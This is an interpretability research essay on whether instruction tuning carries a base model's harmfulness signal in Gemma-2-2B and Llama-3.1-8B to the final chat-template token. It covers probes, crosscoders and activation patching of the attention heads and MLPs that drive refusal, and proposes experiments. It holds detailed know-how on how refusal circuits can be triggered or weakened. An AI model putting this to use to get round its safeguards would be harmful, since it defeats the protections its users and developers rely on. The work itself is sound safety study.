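At every position and layer, the researcher should train a new probe on each model and test it on kinds of harm that were not in its training set. Reusing one model's probe on another would understate the distinction in the second model. Cao and colleagues found this in chat models whose refusals had weakened after further training. At the last template token, the original probe kept 38% of its separation, while a probe retrained on the altered model kept 67%. The researcher should also build separate partitions for each position, with matched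 numbers of regions, several thresholds and many build orders. It would also help to report how many prompts the regions label correctly, since a single prompt can change harmful coverage from 93% to zero.

If probes detect harmfulness at the request's own tokens in the base model, as everyone in the dispute expects, four results are possible at the final token.

| Base model's final token, chat template | Base model's final token, familiar format | What it would mean |
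|---|---|---|
| Probes do no better than words | Probes do no better than words | The information stays at earlier tokens, and tuning brings it forward |
| Probes do no better than words | Probes do clearly better | The base model brings it forward when it expects to answer, and tuning teaches it the template |
| Probes do clearly better, partitions don't | Probes do clearly better, partitions don't | The information is already there but faint, and tuning amplifies it |
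| Both do clearly better | Both do clearly better | The distinction is already prominent, and tuning mainly connects it to refusal |

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a 17-token prompt gives 442 combinations of position and layer, or 1,768 across two models and two formats. The best of so many scores will look impressive by luck alone, so the researcher should choose the layer on one half of the prompts and report the score on the other half. Linear probes take little compute to train, and a small laboratory could easily run the whole experiment.

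The existing results make the last row unlikely for either model in the chat template, because harmful coverage was much lower before tuning than after. For Llama-3.1-8B, the third row looks most probable, given how far its middle layers exceed word counts at their best. Gemma-2-2B is less clear. Its September figures show nothing beyond vocabulary, which fits the first two rows, but a partition would not have detected a faint signal of the kind in the third. The larger Gemma 2 9B is sensitive to the chat format, which is some reason to take the second row seriously.

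## Is the tuned model's final-token signal the base model's earlier one?

Even if the base model's final token lacks the distinction, Rumbelow's account also requires that the signal at the tuned model's final token be the one the base model had at earlier tokens. In the May version of the paper, Rumbelow infers this from a similarity of 0.382 between the tuned model's refusal region and base region 0, which consists almost entirely of earlier tokens and which Rumbelow identifies with harmful content. Rumbelow treats this as a hypothesis worth replicating. That caution is justified, because other matches in the same comparison weaken the case for the hypothesis.

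### Harmless regions also match base region 0

Rumbelow lists four tuned regions that contain final tokens, each with the base region whose mean direction is most similar.

| Final tokens in the tuned region | Harmful prompts | Refused | Most similar base region | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 (the refusal region) | 74% | 75% | 0 | 0.382 |
| 130 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.342 |
| 59 | 0% | 2% | 0 | 0.531 |
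| 4 (arithmetic) | 0% | 0% | 51 | 0.590 |

If region 0 represented harmful content, the harmless regions should be clearly less similar to it than the refusal region is. One is only 0.04 less similar, and the other is 0.149 more similar. The two harmless regions' average similarity, weighted by their final tokens, is 0.401, compared with 0.382 for the refusal region.

The same numbers show how region 0 relates to the difference between refused and harmless prompts. Let $m_R$ be the mean of the refusal region, $m_H$ the mean of a harmless region and $b_0$ the mean of base region 0. All three have length one, so their products are the similarities in the table. For the larger harmless region,

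$$(m_R-m_H)\cdot b_0 = 0.382-0.342 = 0.040$$

and for the smaller one the result is $0.382-0.531=-0.149$. The direction that leads from harmless prompts to refused ones therefore points very slightly towards region 0 in one case and away from it in the other. Whatever the refusal region has in common with region 0, the harmless regions have about as much of it.

Region 0 may just represent the content of a user's request. Only one of its 1,869 members is a final token. The comparison doesn't include the share that came from harmful prompts, but even if all of them did, the region would contain only about six tokens for each of the 300 harmful prompts. The bomb request from the first section has only eight tokens, including the full stop, so the region probably includes many ordinary words along with the alarming ones.

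The arithmetic region is also a problem for a claim specific to harmfulness. The same question, about the sum of a series, founded both the tuned region and its base counterpart, and Rumbelow concludes that tuning left the representation of maths untouched. But the base counterpart contains no final tokens. By the reasoning that Rumbelow applies to refusal, tuning also moved the representations of arithmetic and harmless requests to the final token.

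A broader version of Rumbelow's account would fit the table better. A model that is about to answer needs information about the request's topic, such as cake, bombs or arithmetic, so tuning might bring all of the request's content to the final token, including its harmfulness. Even this is uncertain, because if the tuned regions also contain tokens from inside the requests, those tokens could account for the matches.

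### What the comparison with all pairs rules out

Rumbelow supports the match by comparing its similarity of 0.382 with the similarities of all 15,939 possible pairs of tuned and base regions, which have a median of 0.018. This rules out one explanation, that the match is a chance similarity like those between random directions.

However, the region pairs are far from random. The top 1% have similarities above 0.394, and the highest is 0.708. About 175 pairs are at least as similar as the refusal region and region 0, so similarities this high are common. The median is low mostly because of pairs with nothing in common, such as a region of punctuation in one model and a region of verbs in the other.

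A baseline could support inheritance if it held the kind of token constant and varied only the topic. It would compare the refusal region with base regions for requests about cooking, travel or printers, and tuned regions for those topics with region 0. In the May data, the two harmless regions come closest to this baseline, and they match region 0 about as well as the refusal region does.

### New content or shifted coordinates

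A similarity of 0.382, an angle of about 67 degrees, is also low in absolute terms. When Rumbelow compared the two Gemma models on general text, similarities were typically low, with medians of 0.24 in layer 12 and 0.20 in layer 20.

A low similarity could mean either that tuning created new content or that it kept the content and rotated the directions that represent it. The general text wouldn't help distinguish these possibilities for harmfulness, because few of its passages are requests for anything dangerous.

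One way to test this is to check whether a direction computed in the base model still works in the tuned model. Du and colleagues did this for truthfulness in the Llama-3.1-8B family. They computed a direction from true and false statements in each model, then used it to classify statements on subjects it had not been fitted to. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the fully tuned model's activations about as accurately as the tuned model's own direction did, with differences ranging from 2.3 points lower to 3.8 points higher. It was also about as good at flipping the tuned model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

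The base model's refusal direction had very low similarity to the tuned one and hardly affected the fully tuned model. A change of coordinates across the whole model can't explain this difference, because it would have disrupted truthfulness as well. In Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo results, moral content was likewise preserved much better than refusal. Much of the refusal direction appears to be new in both model families.

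Du and colleagues also moved activations between the models. With factual statements, base activations nearly always worked in the tuned model, while tuned activations often failed in the base model. With refusal the pattern reversed, and the tuned direction worked in the base model. A vector that promotes words such as "Sorry" could cause refusal in both models, because they turn activations into words in much the same way. It wouldn't have to resemble anything the base model uses to process a harmful request.

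The truthfulness comparison is an imperfect control. Its prompts contained four worked examples, so even a base model could predict that an answer had to come next, whereas an ordinary request gives it no such cue. Du and colleagues also chose each refusal direction from candidates at many layers and token positions, based on its effect on behaviour. If the best layer or position differed between the base and tuned models, that would partly explain the low similarity between their refusal directions.

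#### How much a rotated probe can still detect

A probe can still separate harmful from harmless prompts when its direction is far from the best one. Suppose the two groups are three standard deviations apart along the best direction in the tuned model, with equal noise in every direction. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.98. A probe at 35 degrees to it has an AUROC of 0.96, and one at 67 degrees, the angle between the refusal region and region 0, has an AUROC of 0.79.

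*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found this kind of robustness. In four model families, a probe trained on the base model to detect harmful requests did about as well on an instruction-tuned chat model and on a distilled reasoning model (one trained on a stronger model's outputs), although the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. This is the best existing evidence that part of how the base model represents harmful requests survives tuning. However, the paper studied transfer between models, and Rumbelow's claim also involves a change of token.

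OLMo 3 7B shows a similar pattern during training. Directions for seven kinds of harm all turned more between the base model and the first stage of tuning than between any other neighbouring checkpoints. Directions from late pretraining still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the tuned checkpoints. They also steered refusals in the final chat model, though much more weakly than directions from the tuned checkpoints did. The rankings may partly reflect vocabulary, as the earlier results from the untrained network showed, but the steering suggests that the tuned model still uses the older directions to some extent.

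The retrained probes of Cao and colleagues help distinguish a loss of information from a change in its direction. In the chat models whose refusals had weakened after further training on harmless data, retraining the probe recovered roughly half of the separation that the original probe had lost at the last template token, so about that much of the apparent loss came from a change of direction. The rest was a real reduction in how well the model separated the prompts. At the last token of the request, the original probe had lost no separation.

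The final token's coordinates therefore seem easier to disturb than those at the end of the request. Turning a base model into a chat model is a much larger change than a little extra training on harmless data, so it should disturb these coordinates at least as much. A low similarity between the base model's request tokens and the tuned model's final token is therefore weak evidence against inheritance, and the 0.382 similarity is also weak evidence for it.

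### Features that both models share

Crosscoders can compare the two models even if tuning has turned their directions. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this use of them in 2024. As Minder and colleagues describe the method, it gives each feature $j$ one strength $f_j(x)$ for a text $x$ and a separate direction in each model, and reconstructs the two activations as

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{tuned}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}+b^{\text{tuned}}$$

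where the $b$ terms are constants. If a feature is useful only in the tuned model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The usual measure is

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

which is 0.5 for directions of equal length and 1 for a feature with no base direction. Minder and colleagues count a feature as shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and as tuned-only above 0.9.

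The original training method penalised long directions, so it could shrink a weak base direction to zero even when the base model used it. It could also represent one concept with different features in the two models. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to the Gemma-2-2B pair, most of the 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the tuned model failed a check for these errors. The errors were much less common when they dropped the penalty and kept only the strongest features in each batch of text.

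Several of the tuned-only features from the improved method concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to a remark about disliking French people but not at all to a question about how to build a bomb. These features look like evidence that tuning created new refusal signals in the same model pair that Rumbelow studied.

But a crosscoder compares the two models at the same token, so a feature that tuning had only carried to later tokens could look just as new. Suppose both models have the same harm direction at "bomb", and tuning makes it also appear, with equal strength, at the five template tokens after the request. The feature is then active at six tokens in the tuned model and at one of those six in the base model. If the crosscoder uses a single feature for all six, the best-fitting base direction has one sixth of the tuned direction's length.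 That gives $\Delta_j\approx0.92$, which counts as tuned-only.

Minder and colleagues check for features wrongly classed as tuned-only by measuring how well a feature explains the base model's activations relative to the tuned model's. In this example the ratio would be about 0.17, where 0 means that the feature is absent from the base model and 1 that it is equally present in both. Measuring the ratio separately for request tokens and template tokens would show whether tuning extended an existing feature or created a new one. An extended feature would score 1 at "bomb" and 0 in the template, while a new one would score close to 0 everywhere. Minder and colleagues have released their code and crosscoders, so this experiment would take little work.

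Crosscoder work in 2026 has mostly addressed how to decide which features belong to which model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model in advance and shares the rest, because standard crosscoders tend to favour shared features. A harm feature that had moved would fit neither category, since both models have it at request tokens but only the tuned model has it in the template. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) is designed for narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model much less than instruction tuning does.

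Features that count as shared between two models can still have almost opposite directions in them. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found some features like this when comparing an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The usual measure compares only the lengths of the directions, so it can't detect this. The problem should be less severe for a base model and its tuned version, whose activations are much more alike, but anyone who claims that a harm feature is inherited should also report the angle between its two directions.

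### Why agreement between Gemma and Llama doesn't show descent

The September version of Rumbelow's paper uses the round trip to compare Gemma-2-2B with Llama-3.1-8B. Rumbelow follows only the prompt that founded each region, in both directions, instead of the majority of the region's prompts. These are the success rates, averaged over all pairs of layers.

| Gemma regions | Both models before tuning | Both models after tuning |
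|---|---|---|
| Wholly harmful regions | 19% | 44% |
| All regions | 34.5% | 32.4% |

At the layers where the tuned models best separate harmful from harmless prompts, 25 of Gemma's 37 harmful regions transferred successfully between the base and tuned models. When Rumbelow paired the two models' prompts at random, an average of about 3 regions transferred, and the most in any of 2,000 attempts was 11.

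The agreement between the tuned models is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. It also isn't a general effect of tuning, since agreement over all regions fell slightly. Google and Meta seem to have trained their models to group harmful requests in similar ways, despite the differences between the two networks.

But this convergence doesn't show where the grouping came from, because each comparison is between Gemma and Llama at the same stage, and none is between a base model and its own tuned version. Suppose neither base model distinguished weapons requests from fraud requests, and both developers then trained their models to refuse the two in different words. Both tuned models would separate the two kinds of request without having inherited the grouping. The round trip would give the same result if both base models had already grouped the requests this way at earlier tokens and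 tuning had moved the distinction to the final token.

Part of the agreement might also come from the order of the prompts. If the same prompt starts a region in both models, the trip always succeeds, whatever else the regions contain. The first prompt starts a region in every partition, and other early prompts are likely to start one too because there are few regions for them to join. Pairing prompts at random removes this effect from the baseline but not from the real comparison. Prompt order can't easily explain why agreement rose only among harmful regions, but it could account for much of the 34.5% before tuning. Building each partition with an independent prompt order would show how much.

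### Testing the base model's probe on the tuned model's final token

A more direct test of inheritance would be to train a harmfulness probe on the base model's activations inside the request, then apply it unchanged to the tuned model's final token. The prompts should be the closely matched pairs from the previous section, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting differences in vocabulary or punctuation. There should be separate probes for the word that makes the request harmful and for the instruction-end token, and some kinds of harm should be held out for the final test.

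AUROC is a suitable score because it depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. If tuning or the change of position adds the same vector to every activation, all the probe's outputs shift by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. A turned direction does lower the score, so the researcher should also train a new probe on the tuned model's final token and report the fraction of its performance that the old probe achieves:

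$$T=\frac{A_{\text{old}}-0.5}{A_{\text{new}}-0.5}$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the AUROC scores of the old and new probes, and 0.5 is chance. If the old probe scores 0.85 and the new one 0.98, $T$ is about 0.73.

That number would be hard to interpret without probes for unrelated topics. The researcher could train 20 of them on the base model's request tokens, for properties such as whether a request concerns food or asks for a list. These control probes should be about as accurate on those tokens as the harmfulness probe. If their typical $T$ on the tuned model is also 0.73, harmfulness has moved to the final token along with everything else in the request. If it is 0.1, tuning has affected harmfulness differently. If harmfulness were no different from the 20 control properties, its probe would have the highest $T$ by chance about one time in 21.

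| Harmfulness probe on the tuned final token | Topic probes on the tuned final token | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fail | Tuning brings harmfulness in particular forward |
| Works | Work | Tuning brings the request's content forward in general |
| Fails | Work | The tuned signal is mostly new, perhaps a refusal signal |
| Fails | Fail | The coordinates differ too much to tell |

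All the probes should also be tested on the base model's final token. If they already work there, tuning didn't need to move the signal from earlier tokens, and only an improvement after tuning would support Rumbelow's claim. The test set should also include requests that the tuned model wrongly accepts or refuses, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, to distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

For the last row of the table, the researcher could use harmless prompts to learn a linear map from the base model's request tokens to the tuned model's final token, then use that map to transfer the harmfulness probe. If the probe now worked, the final token would carry the same information in different coordinates. For Gemma-2-2B, the second row is the current best guess, because harmless requests and arithmetic matched earlier base-model tokens as well as refused requests did. The results from Llama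 and OLMo suggest that there is also a new refusal signal, in which case the harmfulness probe would work but perform much worse than a newly trained one.

Exemplar Partitioning allows a rougher version of the same test. In the September paper, Rumbelow studied 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B that had each learned to give clues about a secret word without using it. Rumbelow partitioned each version's activations at the start of its replies, ran the original model on the same text, and looked for regions that contained none of the original's activations. In 19 of the 21 versions, at least one such region pointed to the secret word or related words. The same procedure could be used to check which of the base Gemma-2-2B's request tokens fall within the thresholds of the tuned model's final-token regions. If the words of harmful requests fell in the refusal region and the words of harmless ones didn't,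 that would be much better evidence of inheritance than a similarity of 0.382.

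## How the information reaches the final token

A partition can't show how activations got where they are. Even if harmfulness at the tuned model's final token perfectly matched harmfulness at the base model's request tokens, attention might have carried only the word "bomb" forward, and later layers might have computed its harmfulness anew at the final token. To demonstrate the transfer that Rumbelow proposes, a researcher would have to find attention heads that attend to the harmful word or the instruction-end token, trace what they add to the final token, and show that changing the information they take from those earlier tokens changes the reply. There is now decent evidence of this kind for tuned models but very little for base models, which is a problem for a claim about what tuning changed.

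### Patching one activation

Researchers test such routes with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In this example, one run processes the bomb request and the other processes the cake request.

1. Run the tuned model on the bomb request and store its activations at every position and layer.
2. Run it on the cake request and measure how much it prefers "Sorry" to "Sure" as the first word of its reply.
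3. Run the cake request again, but replace the activation at one position and layer with the stored one from the bomb request. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure the preference again.

The difference between the two measurements is the patch's indirect effect. If $m$ is the preference for "Sorry" and $r$ is the chosen activation,

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(\text{cake}\mid r = r_{\text{bomb}}) - m(\text{cake})$$

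Suppose the preference is −6 for the cake request and +4 for the bomb request, a gap of 10. If patching the full stop in layer 9 raises the cake request's preference to −1, the effect is 5, or half of the gap.

A patch at position 11 before the first layer is bound to work because it turns "cake" into "bomb". A patch at position 17 after the last layer is also bound to work because it replaces the activation from which the model selects its first word. The patches between these two can show how the information reaches the final token. If the effect disappears from position 11 in some layer and appears at position 17 in the next, the information moves directly from the harmful word to the final token. If the effect appears at the full stop or the template tokens first, the information passes through those tokens on the way.

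If patching in an activation makes the model refuse the cake request, that activation is sufficient for refusal, but it may not be necessary, because the model may have several routes that can each produce a refusal.

### Heads that carry the signal out of the request

*Refusal mechanisms*, an early set of experiments on the tuned model Llama-2-7b-chat, used almost exactly these prompts. It compared 16 requests to make harmful objects with 16 requests to make harmless ones, such as a pie. Patching had a strong effect at the opening bracket of the template's closing marker, in layers 5 to 15, in addition to the two unsurprising effects. Patching the bracket's activation in layer 9 made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, but the refusal still mentioned pies.

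Most of this effect came from attention in layers 5 to 10, and the experimenters narrowed it down to six heads. Patching only these heads gave a muddled reply, in which the model offered to help but warned that it couldn't provide recipes with illegal ingredients. Doubling their contribution produced an outright refusal. The bracket itself carries no information about bombs, and the prompts differ only in the object, so the heads must have picked up the signal from the object or from the full stop after it. The model still talked about pies, so the heads can't have copied only the word "bomb" and must have moved something like harmfulness from the request to the template.

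The same six heads were not necessary for refusal. When the experimenters replaced these heads' outputs during a harmful request with their outputs from harmless requests, the model still refused, so other routes must exist.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a larger test. In six models, it identified heads that detect harmful content and later heads that contribute to refusal, then swapped only the detection heads' output between paired harmful and neutral prompts. In five of the six models, swaps in both directions changed the refusal heads' contribution. Inserting the detection heads' output from a harmful prompt into a neutral one produced 39% to 71% of the normal difference in that contribution, while the reverse swap removed only 20% to 35% of it. Everything before the swap stayed the same, so the two groups of heads can't merely be responding to a common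 cause.

#### A gate head in Gemma

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-mini. The Gemma model refused all 30 requests in a baseline test, so it was evidently the instruction-tuned version. In each model, Frank found a "gate" attention head in the middle layers that starts a refusal signal and later "amplifier" heads that strengthen it. On politically sensitive prompts, Qwen's gate attends mainly to the sensitive word, but on matched harmless prompts it attends to punctuation. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens.

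To test the gates, Frank swapped each head's activations between matched prompts and measured how likely the model then was to produce the harmless prompt's continuation. The figures are shares of the normal gap in this likelihood between the two prompts.

| Model | Effect of the harmless activation in the sensitive prompt | Effect of the sensitive activation in the harmless prompt | Later heads weakened when the gate is disabled |
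|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.5% | 1.3% | 2 of 3 |

The order of events is well supported, because disabling an early head weakened most of the later heads tested. But the effects are small and barely change behaviour. Disabling Phi's gate left all 30 refusals in place, and an intervention on a whole group of Gemma's heads changed one refusal in 30. Frank also ran the swap on only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, so he may have missed a stronger gate. A gate head may well begin the process that ends in refusal, but most of the information must reach the reply in other ways.

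Attention brings the information to a position, but it seems to be mostly MLPs that use it to make refusal words more likely. When Weng and colleagues altered attention in earlier layers, the refusal evidence at the end of the model shifted. Restoring the later MLPs' normal output removed much more of that shift than restoring later attention did.

#### Where in the request the signal starts

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds that refusal is constructed most actively at the token immediately after the harmful words. It compares that token with the final one by patching 160 pairs of adversarial and benign prompts in two small tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. In "Tell me how to make a bomb.", the token after the harmful word is the full stop, which is also the instruction-end token. In "Tell me how to make a bomb at home using a kettle.", the token after the harmful word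 is "at", while the instruction-end token is still the full stop. Researchers who used only short requests could easily mistake one position for the other.

Patching every position and layer is slow, so *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used gradients on the tuned Gemma-2-2B. It measured the refusal signal at the final token in layer 15 and calculated how sensitive that signal was to small changes in layer 5:

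$$g_i = \frac{\partial\,\big(\hat r\cdot h_{17}^{(15)}\big)}{\partial h_i^{(5)}}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $l$, $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, and 17 is the final position in a prompt as long as the bomb request. The experimenters then looked for sparse autoencoder features that point in the same direction as the gradient.

Gemma answered all three borderline prompts in the experiment. The most influential feature represented sexual content for a question about hugging someone, infectious disease for one about testing a new bacterium, and scams for one about getting a client to pay. Adding any of these features to the prompt made Gemma refuse, usually with a matching reason. For example, with the scam feature, it said it would not provide information on how to scam people.

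An early layer's representation of a request's content can affect the refusal signal ten layers later. But the study summed the gradient over all positions and added the features across the prompt, so it doesn't show which tokens the information came from. Keeping the $g_i$ values separate would be an easy improvement. The study also used only three handmade prompts.

### Most of the effect at the end of the prompt

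Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, tried to locate the causal effect across whole prompts. They used pairs that differed in a few words and replaced parts of the harmful run with their counterparts from the harmless run. Their measure was how far this moved the model's next-word probabilities towards the harmless ones:

$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lvert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}\rvert - \lvert P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}}\rvert$$

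where $P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M)$ is the distribution after replacing component $M$. They divided each prompt into quarters, and the last quarter had by far the largest effect, mostly in late layers. The effect came mainly from MLPs, with attention close to zero in most layers.

Unlike the patching and gradient studies of Llama 2 and Gemma, this study included base models. The pattern looks much the same before tuning, which makes the study less useful as evidence for Rumbelow. The late MLPs' effect was about 0.15 in both the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.01 before tuning and 0.05 after. One would also expect any difference between two prompts to have an effect in late layers near the end of the prompt, because the model predicts the next word from there.

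A more basic problem is that the layer-wise results don't fit the method Ganguli and Moraffah describe, which replaces every activation at a layer with those from the harmless run. The layers above would then receive the same input as in the harmless run, so the output should match the harmless output whichever layer is chosen. Instead, the effect was close to zero in the middle layers and negative in the last. In their worked example, which replaces "bomb" with "book" in the tuned Qwen model, the most likely next word was "calor" before the intervention and "shelter" or "shell" after it. None of these is a plausible start to a refusal or a tutorial. The intervention probably did something other than what the paper describes, and I would put little weight on its results about where the effect occurs.

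### Does the base model lack the route or the template?

If the tuned model relays information about harmfulness to the final token through the template tokens, a base model that never learned to use those tokens might not get that information to the final token in the chat format, even if it carries it forward in ordinary text.

The evidence that template tokens relay information to the final token in tuned models is fairly strong. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground* (Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested six tuned models, including Gemma-2-2B, on harmful and harmless requests of equal length. When the request was harmful, many attention heads at the final token attended less to the request and more to the template. In Llama-3-8B, one head's attention shifted from the word "tea" in a harmless request to the template word "assistant" in a harmful one.

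Leong and colleagues then swapped information between the paired prompts, replacing what the final token's attention heads took from one region with what they took from the same region of the other prompt. They measured the change with a probe for compliance. Swapping the information from the template had a large effect, even when they did it in only a few heads. In most models, swapping the information from the request had a much smaller effect, even across many heads. The final token therefore seems to get most of its information about harm from template tokens that have already gathered it. This fits Frank's finding that the gate attends to the sensitive word while the amplifiers attend to formatting. However, the probe reads the model's last layer, so this comparison measures an internal signal and not the reply.

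Zhao and colleagues saw fewer refusals without the template tokens. Those tokens could relay information about harmfulness, or they could signal that an assistant's reply comes next. Removing them takes away both, so the drop in refusals doesn't show which explanation is right.

In a base model, training has probably done little to shape the activations at the turn markers, so the attention heads there may read from nearly arbitrary earlier tokens. If so, no relay would carry the harmfulness distinction to the final token, regardless of what the base model represents at "bomb".

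This explanation has limits. A head at the final token can still attend directly to "bomb", and the final token in Gemma's template is an ordinary line break. In the September experiment, the Llama base model separated up to half of the harmful prompts in the chat format, so unfamiliar markers don't block all the information. Weng and colleagues also found that early attention makes harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart at the last input token in all 36 of their models, half of which were base models. Attention in base models evidently carries some relevant information forward, although in the early layers it could be little more than which words the prompt contains.

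The template explanation seems at least as likely as Rumbelow's for Gemma, and less likely for Llama. Both could be partly true, since tuning could bring the harmfulness distinction forward by teaching the model to relay it through the template markers.

### The clearest separation is in the wrong layer

In Rumbelow's September results, the intervention worked best at a different layer from the one with the cleanest separation. This can happen because each layer adds to what is already at the final token, so a distinction can keep growing there after the model has finished using it.

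A head that contributes little directly to the output can also matter a great deal. When Frank ranked Qwen's heads by their direct contribution to refusal words, the gate came 292nd out of 1,152, with less than 1% of the total, so looking only for the largest contributions would have missed it.

The May comparison should be interpreted with caution because it looked at layer 20 of Gemma, while Frank's gate head in that model is in layer 13. If the transfer happens around layer 13, several more layers have changed the result by layer 20, so a low similarity to the base model's earlier tokens would not be surprising. A search for the transfer should cover all layers and rank them by their effect on the reply.

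### Models that reason before they answer

In the models discussed so far, the reply starts right after the final token of the prompt. Many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, which may run to hundreds of tokens, so whether they refuse can be determined after the prompt has ended.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether four open models had already decided whether to comply by the end of the prompt. For each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, they generated five chains of reasoning and five replies from each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied much less when the chain was held fixed, which suggests that the decision was not already made by the end of the prompt. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation with the chain fixed was only 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

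They also regenerated the reasoning from successive sentences for 32 prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

These prompts were chosen because the reasoning affected whether the model refused. Many other prompts led to refusal every time, especially in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In those cases, the model may have decided to refuse at the end of the prompt, before it began reasoning, or it may have reached the same decision in every chain of reasoning.

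Weng and colleagues found a matching pattern in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, though less well in the middle. The MLPs added little refusal evidence a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but a great deal just before the visible answer. With reasoning switched off, they added nearly as much at the same point, which then came directly after the prompt.

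Refusal therefore seems to depend more on where the answer starts than on where the prompt ends. This doesn't undermine Rumbelow's experiments, because neither Gemma-2-2B nor Llama-3.1-8B reasons before answering. But in a reasoning model, a comparison at the prompt's final token could miss the harmfulness distinction entirely, even if tuning does carry it forward to the start of the answer.

### Swapping parts between base and tuned models

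What a head adds at the final token depends on three things:

$$o_{17} = \sum_{i=1}^{17} A_{17,i}\,W x_i$$

Here $A_{17,i}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to position $i$, $x_i$ is the activation there, and $W$ is a matrix that determines what the head copies. Suppose that "bomb" has a harmfulness component of 10 in both models and that $W$ copies it unchanged. If the base model's head gives "bomb" 2% of its attention, it adds 0.2 units of harmfulness to the final token. If tuning raises the share to 20%, the head adds 2 units. Tuning would have the same effect if it left the share at 2% and made $W$ copy harmfulness ten times as strongly, so measurements at the final token alone can't show which change occurred.

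Two studies come close to testing whether tuning reuses existing routes to the final token. One, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), patched small models before and after training them to refuse one of two copying tasks. It concludes that refusal training builds directly on circuits from pretraining, and that the models refuse too much when the two tasks share a circuit. This supports the idea that tuning reuses existing routes, though copying tasks are very different from judging whether a request is dangerous.

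*Representational Inertia* (2026) put base models' activations into versions of the same models that had been fine-tuned to refuse. When the fine-tuning had adjusted all the weights, the Qwen2.5-7B versions kept refusing whichever layer the activations went into, and Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing when they went in at any layer before the last few. If the swap covers every prompt position, the base model's activations must contain enough information for the tuned layers above to recognise a harmful request. If this still works near the top of the network, few layers remain to move that information to later tokens, which would favour the view that the base model already has it close to where the reply begins. With lighter fine-tuning, Llama stopped refusing when the activations went in at much shallower layers, so how the information reaches the final token may depend on how developers tune a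 model.

The deciding test would use closely matched prompts of equal length in a base model and its tuned version. In both models, the researcher would patch activations from the bomb request into the cake request at the same layers and positions, covering the harmful word, the full stop and each template token. The researcher would then measure how much the reply and a harmfulness probe at the final token change. If patching "bomb" in the middle layers moves the probe equally far in both models, the base model already carries information about harmfulness to the final token. Patching other words, such as "chair" for "cake", would show whether any content reaches the final token equally well.

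The researcher would then move parts of the tuned model into the base model, one at a time, and check whether the harmfulness distinction becomes clearer at the final token.

| Part taken from the tuned model | What it would mean if this part were enough |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the template markers | The base model had the route but didn't recognise the format |
| Attention weights, used only at the final token | Tuning taught the final token to fetch harmfulness directly |
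| Attention weights, used only at the template tokens | Tuning taught the template to gather harmfulness, and the base model could already read it from there |
| MLP weights | The information was already at the final token, and tuning amplified it there |

The first two results could look alike if the base model needs both changes, so the researcher should also test the parts in combination. Swapping only the attention weights that set $A$, and then only those that set $W$, would show whether tuning changed which tokens the heads attend to or what they copy. A transplant can also fail because the two models' weights are no longer compatible, so the researcher should check that the altered base model still predicts ordinary text about as well as before.
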